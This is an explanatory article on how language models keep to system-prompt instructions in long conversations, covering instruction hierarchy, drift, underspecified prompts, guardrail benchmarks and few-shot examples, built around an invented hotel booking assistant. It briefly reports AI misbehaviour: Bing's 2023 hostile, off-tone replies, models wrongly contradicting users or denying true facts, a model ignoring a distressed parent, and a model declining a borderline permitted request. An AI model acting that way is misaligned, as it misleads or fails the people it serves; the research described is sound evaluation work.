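# How well language models follow their instructions when long conversations take unplanned turns

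## How a chat model receives its instructions, and what an unanticipated turn is

A chat assistant is a program that answers typed messages. Most now run on a large language model, a neural network that developers have trained to continue text. The same model can serve a bank or a language school, and much of the difference in its behaviour comes from the system prompt, a set of instructions that whoever deploys the model writes in advance, places before the conversation and means to apply throughout. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply, and a conversation can run to dozens of them. Eventually a user sends a kind of message that the prompt's author didn't have in mind when writing the rules or choosing the examples, which makes that turn unanticipated. Models often handle such turns badly, and the people who cause them are mostly ordinary users with ordinary needs.

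### One sequence of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), produces a likely next token, and repeats. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, explains that chat models work the same way. Developers train a base model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it (train it further) on text in the form of messages. When the model is in use, software converts each conversation into a single sequence, with short control markers that show where a message begins and whether its role is system, user or assistant. The software then adds a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

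By default the model keeps nothing between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless: with every request the developer's program sends the whole conversation history, meaning all earlier user messages and model replies, and the model reads it again. (A feature in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a few minutes, so that the program sends only what is new. The history still forms part of the input.) Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, write the input at turn *i* as

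*s, a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂, *b*₂, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ

where *s* is the system prompt, each *a* a user message and each *b* a reply. The model has to produce *b*ᵢ. At turn 14, then, it reads the system prompt, fourteen user messages and thirteen of its own replies, and the system prompt makes up a smaller part of the whole than it did at turn 1.

The model needs the conversation history because users rarely repeat their whole request. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) applied fixed detection rules to 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those from PRISM, the last message left out at least one element of the request that had appeared earlier.

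Many authors add demonstrations, which are sample inputs with the desired replies, for the model to imitate. These work through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or pattern from text in its input without any change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training). An author can put the samples in the system prompt or present them as earlier turns, since, as Anthropic notes, the assistant messages in the history need not have come from the model. Samples presented as earlier turns carry the same role markers as a real exchange.

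### A hotel assistant at turn 14

An invented example puts these pieces together. A hotel runs a booking assistant whose system prompt contains five rules:

1. Discuss only this hotel, its rooms and its services.
2. Keep every reply under 80 words.
3. Cancellation is free until 48 hours before arrival. After that, charge the first night, without exceptions.
4. Change or cancel a booking only for the guest who made it, after checking the name and booking number.
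5. Stay cheerful, and close every reply with an offer to book another stay.

Three sample dialogues follow. In one, a guest books a double room. In another, a guest moves a stay by a day. In the last, a guest cancels because a meeting was called off, and the assistant quotes the fee and suggests new dates.

A woman arranging a family gathering talks to the assistant for thirteen turns about rooms, parking and breakfast, and all goes well. At turn 14 she writes that her father, who had booked his own room for tomorrow night, died this morning, and she asks the assistant to cancel it. Rule 4 allows only the guest who made a booking to cancel it. Rule 3 requires a charge for the first night. Rule 5 requires a cheerful tone and an offer of another stay, and the nearest sample dialogue is the one about the meeting. A receptionist would set half of this aside and fetch a manager, but the prompt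 doesn't tell the assistant to hand conversations over to staff. Following the prompt usually serves the user well, but here a reply that followed all five rules would be grotesque.

### Priority as a learned habit

If the woman had merely changed her mind and wanted the fee waived, whether the model held to rule 3 would depend on its training. The application sets the role of each message, as OpenAI (2024) specified for its own models, but the role label does not enforce the rules. Unless the deployer builds a separate check, no part of the program compares the reply with the system prompt and blocks a breach. The precedence of system messages is "not directly programmed but learned" (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), so it can fail through incidental error as well as manipulation. Engineers often compare the system prompt's rank to privilege in an operating system, but the comparison overstates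 the model's reliability, because an operating system refuses forbidden operations.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, showed how a developer can teach a model the ranking. They argued that models often gave a system prompt no more weight than text from a user, and they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For user instructions compatible with the system prompt, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across system and user messages and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For user instructions that conflicted with the system prompt, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them, or to refuse if it could not do so.

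Such training produces a tendency, which can depend on the wrong cue. The experiments in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) used models fine-tuned on system prompts that contained only the key instruction. When other text came before that instruction, the models became much worse at telling system text from user text. They had learned to favor whatever came nearest the start of the sequence. If a model has this tendency, putting a harmless paragraph about the hotel's history above the five rules could make it follow them less reliably.

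Developers are still working on the problem. In March 2026, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues released *IH-Challenge*, a dataset for teaching the ranking by reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for better replies. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) says recent evaluations of commercial models show that the ranking is brittle. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority, and presents it as a target for training. The company adds that no training process can completely cover the many unusual cases that arise in real use. Much of the research on instruction ranking concerns attackers who write messages to make a model break its rules, but a model can also fail users with no such aim, like the bereaved daughter, for more ordinary reasons.

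### Following, conflict and drift

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following, which is whether a reply satisfies a given instruction, from the instruction hierarchy, which determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. If the hotel assistant writes 120 words because it rambled, it has failed to follow rule 2, but if it does so because the user asked for every detail, it has put the user's request above the rule. Guo and colleagues warn that a failure to follow an instruction can look like a failure to prioritise it, so a test of priority should first establish that the model obeys the rule when no other instruction conflicts with it.

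Researchers mostly test constraints, which are requirements on the model's replies that a judge can mark as met or not met. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a set of test conversations, uses constraints gathered from real chats and includes only those on which several language models, acting as judges, could usually agree. For example, "Answer in at most 100 words" is suitable, but "Write a creative response" is too subjective. A guardrail is a constraint in a system prompt that limits what the assistant may do or say. Mu and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any specification that can be objectively passed or failed, and by that definition the real system prompts they collected had 5.1 guardrails on average. Rules 1, 3 and 4 of the hotel prompt are guardrails. Rule 5 is only partly a constraint, because anyone can check for the closing offer but people will disagree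 about cheerfulness.

Instruction drift is a decline in how well a model's replies follow a standing instruction as a conversation goes on. Li and colleagues measured it by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At every round they replaced the incoming message with a fixed test question and scored the answer with a small program, such as a language detector. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both since superseded, drifted markedly within the eight rounds. Since the test questions did not get harder, the decline must have come from the preceding conversation. The trouble at the hotel had a different cause, because the five rules would have fitted the father's death just as badly if the woman had opened the conversation with it. A real failure at turn 14 can have both causes, and it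 will rarely be possible to tell them apart from the transcript alone.

Newer models still drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2026 work by Robinette and colleagues, which found that compliance falls as conversations get longer in several model architectures.

### Bing in February 2023

The best-known early case involved the chat version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. About a week after Microsoft opened it to a limited number of users, the company's blog post *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of fifteen or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model at times mirrored the user's tone. The company also admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chat for "social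 entertainment". *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) cites an exchange from the Washington Post in which the chatbot described itself as "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a journalist.

Within days, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and fifty per day, and had users clear the context before starting again. According to the company's data, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. The cap limited the length of chats but did nothing about what users might say within those five turns. By 8 March, the limits had risen to ten turns per session and 120 per day, according to Digital Trends (2023). Today's systems are very different, and Canaverde and colleagues routinely run their tests to fifty turns. Bing's behaviour in 2023 therefore does not show how often a current assistant fails.

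### Kinds of unanticipated turn

Whether a turn is unanticipated depends on the prompt as much as on the message. A question about wheelchair access is routine for a hotel's assistant if the prompt's author anticipated it. For the assistant with the five rules, the likely unanticipated turns fall into seven kinds.

| Kind | Example at the hotel |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope request | "Can you also cancel my phone contract?" |
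| Change of subject | "Leave the room for now. Is the pool open in winter?" |
| Conflict with a rule | "Write out the full terms, however long they are." |
| Revised or withdrawn constraint | "Forget the quiet room, we'd rather be near the lift." |
| Repeated pushback | "That's the third time I've asked. Waive the fee." |
| Late detail | "By the way, one of us uses a wheelchair," after the choice of room |
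| Case the rules cover badly | "My father died this morning. Please cancel his room." |

Out-of-scope requests are hard to identify because a prompt's author also leaves most permissible requests unmentioned. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a bot that sells cars. It should comply if a user asks it to speak Spanish, even though the prompt doesn't mention Spanish, but not if a user asks it to explain the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes the flow of fluids. The model has to infer the boundary from the purpose of the prompt. In a test case from RealGuardrails, the benchmark of Mu and colleagues, a user asks an assistant that writes sales emails to write to Apple's chief executive about a subscription the user cannot cancel. This is a request for an email but not a sales email, and one model politely declined while another wrote it.

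Prompt authors should expect users to change the subject, though studies differ on how often this happens. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 recruited participants chat about tasks they chose themselves, then classified each user message. Completely new requests made up 12.5% of all messages, or about 17% excluding opening messages, while 57% of all messages extended the current task. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that 36.4% of user messages after the first were new, self-contained requests. The *ThoughtTrace* participants worked in ten-minute windows and could start a new chat at any time, which may explain some of the difference.

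An unanticipated turn can also make an assistant less likely to complete its task. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, had a language model play difficult customers of booking, airline and retail assistants. Of the four behaviours they tested, wandering off the subject lowered the rate of completed tasks the most, by 29.1% on average relative to cooperative users. The set-up partly explains the size of that drop, since the simulated customers complained whenever the assistant ignored their digressions, and each conversation was limited to thirty steps. GPT-4.1-mini was the least affected of the five models, with drops of about 4% on one test and 13% on the other. Impatience, the study's version of pushback, ranged from urging to threats and abuse, and generally reduced task completion less than digressions did.

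Outright revisions seem rarer. In the study by Jin and colleagues, 2.9% of messages retried or revised an earlier request, and 2.3% asked for new variations. Revisions still matter in tasks where a single one undoes much earlier work, such as travel planning. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates travellers who roll back a requirement several turns later, or who switch between two itineraries and then want them merged. A late detail differs from a revision because the user retracts nothing, and only adds a fact that was already true when the assistant committed to an answer without it.

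One message can belong to several kinds. The request at turn 14 conflicts with rule 4 and adds a late detail, but it is mainly a case the rules cover badly. OpenAI compares its own rules for models to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings and clarifications. A hotel's system prompt has no such rulings to supplement it. Its author could have added a line about bereavement, or about calling a member of staff, if either had come to mind. Without one, the model must still reply at once, and it will draw on something other than the prompt to fill the gaps.

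## Gaps in the prompt and what the model fills them with

A system prompt never fully specifies how an assistant should behave. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their example is a travel adviser whose prompt sets the task and a casual tone, rules out handling bookings and tells the model to clarify ambiguous preferences. It does not mention visas or the weather. If a user wants a seven-day trip to China in July, one model may bring up the visa and another may not, and both will have followed the prompt.

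Underspecification is also common in human language, according to linguistic research cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), but a listener who is unsure can ask the speaker. A chat model can ask the user what she meant, but it can't ask the prompt's author, who takes no part in the conversation. When the hotel assistant reads that a guest's father has died, it can't find out whether the hotel still wants to charge for the first night. Its reply will decide the matter for the hotel, at least until a member of staff notices.

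Where the prompt gives no instruction, the model follows its defaults, the ways it tends to reply when not told otherwise. Most of these come from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Prompt authors rely on defaults constantly. The hotel's five rules, for example, don't tell the assistant to write grammatical sentences or to answer in the language of the question, and they don't need to. A gap does harm only where the default differs from what the author would have wanted.

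### How often models guess what the author left out

To find out how often the two coincide, Yang and colleagues collected twenty plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Some requirements came from published prompts, and a language model proposed the rest by brainstorming likely failures or criticising sample outputs. The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten, with every requirement stated and omitted equally often. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini answered under these prompts. Small programs or an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether a reply meets a requirement) checked the replies against all twenty requirements. The judge agreed with a human annotator 95.6% of the time.

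Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the models' accuracy on it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Still, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers count as a successful guess. How often the models guessed successfully depended heavily on the kind of requirement.

| Requirements | Share that models guessed |
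|---|---|
| *By subject* | |
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| *By scope* | |
| Apply to every reply | 53.2% |
| Apply only under some condition | 22.9% |
| *By origin* | |
| Published prompts | 65.2% |
| Brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Errors in sample outputs | 21.5% |

Conditional requirements matter most when a conversation takes an unanticipated turn, and models guessed fewer than a quarter of these requirements. Examples include "Warn about weather that could affect the planned activities" and any rule about what to do when a guest has died. A model can learn in training to open with a summary, because that suits almost any reply, but training gives it less guidance on a corner case in one company's service.

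The rows on origin suggest that prompt writers spend their effort in the wrong place. Models already met about two-thirds of the requirements in published prompts without being told to. Only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the full set. The low figure for requirements that came from errors is less informative, because the researchers found those requirements by looking at what smaller models got wrong, so they were bound to be harder to guess.

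The 41.1% depends on which requirements the researchers collected, so it is not a general rate. On two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the models guessed only 25.1% of the unstated requirements. The prompts were synthetic, and the three models are now old. But the gap between stated and unstated requirements appeared in every task, and Yang and colleagues report that their findings also held for a newer reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

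### Guesses that change with the prompt or the model

A correct guess is also less dependable than an instruction. When the researchers varied which other requirements a prompt stated, accuracy on an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Some of the variation in stated requirements came from conflicts between them, and with the conflicting requirements removed, the standard deviation was 0.8% for stated requirements and more than 7% for unstated ones. For example, whether the travel adviser gave safety guidelines for people travelling alone varied widely from prompt to prompt, although this requirement conflicted with none of the others. Adding a rule about parking may therefore change how the assistant handles something unrelated.

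Updating a model has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 under the same prompts. Most updates made little difference or helped, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that a reader could skim, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. Providers sometimes make such updates without telling the developers who build on their models. If the hotel's assistant happened to treat bereaved guests kindly in spring, an update could end that by autumn even if nobody changed the prompt, and checking the five written rules would not reveal it.

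### Defaults tied to the wrong cue

Unusual messages can also trigger a default behaviour that suits neither the prompt's author nor the user. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. Each dataset also contains unintended patterns. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, show that models learn these patterns too, and then produce the behaviour when only the unintended pattern is present.

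Some of the resulting failures are bizarre. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In a similar test, it wrongly rejected "Does 2+5=7?" in all twenty attempts but never rejected "Can 2+5=7?". The model plainly could do the sum, and the wording determined whether it contradicted the user. When a parent told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that the son's friend was crying, the model took the message for a riddle and explained that the boy was a donkey.

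The training data of commercial models is secret, so Murray and colleagues looked for the causes of faulty replies in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. They built a tool that takes a faulty reply, finds training examples with similar replies, and counts the features their prompts share. Tülu 3 tended to write code when a user phrased an ordinary request in elaborate language. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

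In another case, the researchers tested the cause directly. Tülu 3 learned to push back against users from a dataset of about 11,000 prompts. About 250 of these asked about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model then denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples, or added examples that answered questions about real inventions, the models denied true facts less often. These experiments left out the later reinforcement learning that commercial models go through, but in the released versions of Tülu 3, such habits survived the later stages of training, sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger. They also persisted in the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

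It is hard to say how often ordinary users meet such failures. Murray and colleagues found theirs with an automated search that repeatedly generates prompts similar to those that have already caused failures, so its success rate measures how easily one can find them. When the search looked for replies that attended to a task but ignored other needs, such as distress, 91% of its final prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one, compared with 39% for Opus 4.5 and 12% for Haiku 4.5. Models generally still failed in tens of percent of samples after the researchers rephrased the prompts, so the failures did not depend only on exact wording. The message at the hotel resembles these cases because it reports a death in the form of a routine cancellation.

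When Murray and colleagues repeated the search with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its own Claude applications, failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, though they did not disappear. The detailed instructions may have steered the models towards the right behaviour, but length alone may also have helped, by making the input look less like the short questions on which the model had learned the habit. Putting any earlier exchanges before a question about an invention made Tülu 3 deny true facts less often, even when those exchanges were examples of denial. A hotel with five short rules should probably expect less protection than Anthropic's prompts gave. The search with Anthropic's prompts tried only single messages, so it does not show how often such failures occur fourteen turns into a conversation.

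### A catch-all rule

A prompt's author who cannot list every odd request can still write a general rule, such as telling the assistant to decline anything outside its job. RealGuardrails, a benchmark by Mu and colleagues, tests whether models apply such rules. The researchers took 14 system prompts from real assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, edited them for clarity, and added a stay-on-task instruction to each. The sales-email assistant's prompt, for example, told it not to engage with topics outside the scope of its instructions. When asked to write an email to Apple's chief executive, GPT-4o declined, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model given the same rule, wrote it.

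This case comes from a set of 239 that the researchers wrote by hand. The user's message fits the system prompt in some cases and conflicts with it in others, but none uses an attacker's tricks. A second set of 504 distractor cases fills the input with 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role-play, to draw the model away from its instructions. Mu and colleagues had attackers in mind for this set, but a user who has the assistant translate ten sentences before returning to the subject would create a similar history. GPT-4o judged whether each reply kept to the guardrails, and agreed with the researchers' labels on 94% of a sample.

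OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) contains newer scores than those Mu and colleagues published in 2025. GPT-5 Mini-R is an internal version of GPT-5-Mini that OpenAI trained further on Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge dataset.

| Model | Handwritten cases passed | Distractor cases passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% | Mu and colleagues |
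| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.3% | 61.9% | Mu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.2% | 48.0% | Mu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% | Mu and colleagues |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% | Mu and colleagues |
| GPT-5-Mini | 82% | 88% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 Mini-R | 89% | 95% | OpenAI |

The older scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, failed about a third of the handwritten cases, and o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, failed half as many. The newer scores show clear progress on distractors. On the handwritten cases, though, GPT-5-Mini did no better than o3-mini, and it still failed about one case in nine after further training. With only 239 cases, differences of a few points mean little. The handwritten score also imperfectly measures how models treat unexpected requests, because Mu and colleagues made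 about half of these cases by adding a list of banned words to the prompt, and avoiding a banned word takes a different skill from recognising that an email to Apple's chief executive isn't a sales email.

A catch-all rule to decline other topics doesn't help much with the father's death either, because cancelling a room is clearly part of the assistant's job.

### The cost of adding rules

Developers can write a rule for each new case they find, but models can become less likely to follow every rule as the number grows. Mu and colleagues tested this by adding between one and twenty guardrails to the prompt of a real text-adventure game, inspired by the 1990 computer game *The Secret of Monkey Island*. Each guardrail required the model to output a specific text under a particular condition. The researchers then sent the messages that triggered the guardrails, one after another in random order,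 and passed a conversation only if the model handled every guardrail correctly. They ran 100 conversations for each number of guardrails. The pass rates of all five models approached zero as the number rose to twenty, even without conflicting instructions or attacks, although o3-mini held up particularly well.

A model can keep most of its guardrails and still have a pass rate near zero, because a single slip fails the whole conversation. If it had an independent 80% chance of keeping each of twenty guardrails, it would pass only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of conversations. Twenty guardrails also take at least twenty turns to trigger, so conversations in this test get longer as the number of guardrails grows.

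Yang and colleagues scored each requirement separately and used single requests, which removes both complications. When a prompt stated one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated nineteen, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If the requirements were independent, a reply would meet all nineteen with these probabilities:

0.987¹⁹ ≈ 0.78 at the accuracy for a single requirement

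0.850¹⁹ ≈ 0.05 at GPT-4o's accuracy with nineteen

Small errors add up even if the rules don't interfere with each other, but most of the decline in performance comes from lower accuracy on each rule.

Some of that drop reflects conflict between requirements. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5%. For instance, asking for a code explanation that beginners could follow made models worse at describing how the code handles errors. Accuracy also fell on requirements with no obvious conflict, such as using analogies and examples, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 81.3% once the prompt was full. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited capacity to follow many instructions at once.

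Stating a rule that the model would have obeyed anyway can therefore do harm, because it competes with the rules that the model needs to read. The researchers tried a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state and left the others to the model's defaults. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy across all requirements by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Prompt writers have to choose the subset again for each model, though, because defaults differ between models and change with updates.

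### Why authors don't find the gaps

Prompt writers would need to know where a model's defaults fail to choose their rules this well, and they rarely test in a way that would show them. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people who aren't AI experts design prompts. The participants tested opportunistically rather than systematically and overgeneralised from single results, so one good or bad reply could decide their view of an instruction. Yang and colleagues describe a similar routine among developers, who write a short prompt, try it, and add an instruction whenever a reply displeases them. A prompt written this way covers the failures its writer has seen but may miss others.

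Yang and colleagues also calculated how many examples an author would have to inspect to discover a missing requirement. Suppose that the requirement is relevant to a share *r* of messages, that the model violates it in a share *v* of those, and that the author notices a violation with probability *n*. Each example then reveals the gap with probability *rvn*, and to find it with probability *s* the author must inspect

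*N* = log(1 − *s*) / log(1 − *rvn*)

examples, assuming that they are independent. If a requirement is relevant to a fifth of messages, the model violates it half the time and the author always notices, then *rvn* is 0.1, and finding the gap with 95% probability takes 29 examples. An author who looks at three replies, which is easy to mistake for a reasonable check, has a 27% chance of seeing it. And because defaults shift, the author would have to repeat the inspection after every change to the prompt or the model.

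Reading a sample of conversations is an impractical way to find rare failures. If one conversation in a thousand at the hotel involved a death, and the assistant mishandled every one of them, the author would have to read about 3,000 conversations for the same 95% chance of seeing one. The formula assumes that authors sample messages as real users send them. Authors can find rare failures with far fewer messages by writing their own tests, but only for situations they think of.

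## Why examples do not cover the edge cases

Prompt writers who struggle to put a behaviour into a rule often add examples instead. Three sample dialogues can convey more about how a hotel talks to its guests than a page of instructions. But the writer has to think of the situations in the examples too, so examples tend to miss the same situations that rules do. The model may also pick up something from the examples that the writer didn't intend.

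### What a model takes from samples

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, mostly used the examples in its prompt to identify which task to perform from those it had learned in training, although the term "in-context learning" suggests that a model learns a new skill from them. A few sentence pairs can't teach a model French, so a model that translates well after reading them must have learned French in training. With a prompt that contained only the names of the two languages, one version of GPT-3 translated about as well as it did with ten examples. It did clearly worse with a single example, because it treated the example and the new sentence as parts of the same story.

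Examples also show a model the format of a reply and the range of possible answers. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) describes an experiment in which Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in examples with random ones, and accuracy on several classification tasks barely fell. Those models apparently learned little from the link between question and answer. Larger models rely on it more. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which larger models followed examples that contradicted what they had learned in training, while smaller models could not. A capable model may therefore follow a badly chosen example more closely than a weaker model would.

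Suppose the hotel's author wrote the three sample dialogues to fit the five rules, with replies of about forty words. The samples are all reasonable, but copying any of their shared features would spoil the reply to the woman whose father has died.

| Feature | In the samples | Copied at turn 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | An answer, then an offer | News of the cancellation, then an offer |
| Range of answers | Book, move or cancel | No handover to staff |
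| Tone | Cheerful | Cheerful |
| Length | About 40 words | Two brisk sentences about a death |
| Guessed rule | Anyone who cancels hears the fee and some new dates | A fee and new dates for a dead man's room |

Models sometimes copy answers from the examples instead of working out new ones. Some did this in early trials for *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which tests how well models analyse physics measurements. The researchers then made sure that no correct answer matched one in the preceding examples, so copying could not earn marks.

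Examples can also change how a model interprets a question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes asking a base model an ambiguously worded question in Russian about how long crows sit on their eggs. Without examples, the model gave the number of eggs. After one example, which asked for the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season. After two short examples, it gave the incubation time, as intended. Although the Pushkin example had nothing to do with crows, its request for a date may have made a season look like the right kind of answer. This is a single anecdote about a model without post-training, but the paper calls such sensitivity undesirable.

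### Several rules fit the same samples

A few examples rarely determine a single rule, so the rule a model guesses from them causes the most trouble in unanticipated turns. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks for the match for the USA. Both examples fit the rule "name the capital", which gives Washington, and the rule "name the largest city", which gives New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would have ruled out the capital rule.

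Their analysis builds on a common theory of in-context learning, in which the model behaves as if it weighed candidate rules by Bayes' theorem. In simplified form, the odds between rules *A* and *B* after *N* samples are

P(*A* | samples) / P(*B* | samples) = P(*A*) / P(*B*) × ∏ P(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ, *A*) / P(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ, *B*)

where *x*ₙ is the input in sample *n*, *y*ₙ is its reply, and the product runs over all *N* samples. The first ratio on the right expresses how plausible each rule was before the samples, given the model's training and any written instructions. If both rules predict the same reply to a sample, that sample contributes a factor of 1 and the odds stay the same, however many such samples the author adds. Samples on which the rules disagree do shift the odds, and because the factors multiply, the wrong rule loses ground exponentially. Real models only approximate this, and the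 theory includes an error term for the difference.

Tong and colleagues also tested the idea on two Qwen3 models, which had to name the sport associated with a country. The models were right 56% and 60% of the time when given eight samples that used distinctive national sports, but only 16% and 20% of the time when given eight samples that several rules could explain. The task is artificial, but the number of samples was the same, so the gap must come from the choice of samples.

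At the hotel, one candidate rule is to quote the fee and suggest new dates whenever someone cancels. Another is to do so when the reason is ordinary, but to offer sympathy and stop selling when something terrible has happened. Both rules produce the same reply to the guest whose meeting fell through, so ten more dialogues about cancelled meetings wouldn't help the model choose between them, and neither do the samples about booking a room and moving a stay. The choice then depends on the first ratio, where the model's training and the hotel's prompt probably favor different rules. Training will have given the model some habit of responding to grief, whereas rule 3 ends with the words "without exceptions".

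*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) examined which rule models prefer when the examples fit more than one. In one test, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. The researchers then used positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews to see which rule the models had adopted. Both versions of GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment.

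They also tried to steer the models towards less favoured features, such as topic, length or punctuation. Without help, the version trained to follow instructions used the intended feature in 30.5% of test cases on average. A written instruction added 24.2 percentage points, samples that resolved the ambiguity added 21.1, and an explanation after each sample added 33.8. Even with the instruction, the model used the wrong feature in nearly half the cases. When its preference was strong, as with sentiment over punctuation, neither the instruction nor the clearer samples overcame it. Current models follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, so these figures are out of date, but a few samples will still fit more than one rule.

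### How often a conversation goes beyond the samples

The following numbers are invented, to illustrate how gaps add up over a conversation. Suppose that 20% of the turns at the hotel fall evenly into 100 rare kinds, so that each kind accounts for 0.2% of turns. An unusually diligent author writes samples for 50 of these kinds, and the other 50 still account for 10% of turns. If turns are independent, the probability that a conversation of 30 turns includes at least one uncovered turn is

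1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Adding examples lowers this probability slowly. To bring it below one half, the author would have to cover 89 of the 100 kinds. The remaining eleven make up 2.2% of turns, so the probability that at least one of them appears in 30 turns is 1 − 0.978³⁰ ≈ 0.49.

Turns aren't independent. After the message about her father, the woman's next few messages will probably concern his death too. If uncovered turns always came in blocks of five, a conversation of 30 turns would contain six blocks, and the probability that at least one was uncovered would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Fewer conversations would go beyond the samples, but those that did would stay there longer. Some kinds of rare request are also more common than others, so an author who covers the most common kinds first will do better than the illustration suggests.

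More importantly, a model can still handle a turn that the samples don't cover. None of the hotel's samples mentions a cot, yet any current model could answer a parent who asks for one. If one turn in ten were uncovered and the model handled 90% of those well, it would fail on 1% of all turns, and a 30-turn conversation would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, chance of at least one failure. Models often generalise from samples to different cases. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), for example, samples generally helped two Gemini models with algebra problems outside the samples' range.

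### Failures traced to missing samples

The most direct evidence that gaps in examples matter comes from agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (*Inference-Time Distillation*, 2025) wanted a cheap model, GPT-4.1-mini, to do work that normally needs an expensive one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded the expensive model doing 147 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated email, calendar and music apps. The cheap model then attempted 168 new tasks. At each step, software picked the three most relevant passages from the recordings and added them to the prompt as examples.

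The cheap model completed 55% of the new tasks with samples and 28% without. Even with samples, it failed 53 tasks that the expensive model had completed. For each of these, an LLM judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, identified the decisive step at which the two models diverged and examined the samples the cheap model had been given there. The judge connected the failure to the samples in 48 cases. In 33 of these (69%), it found a coverage gap, meaning that no sample showed the behaviour the step needed. It attributed about 8% of the 48 to contradictory samples and only 2% to the model ignoring a behaviour that the samples did show.

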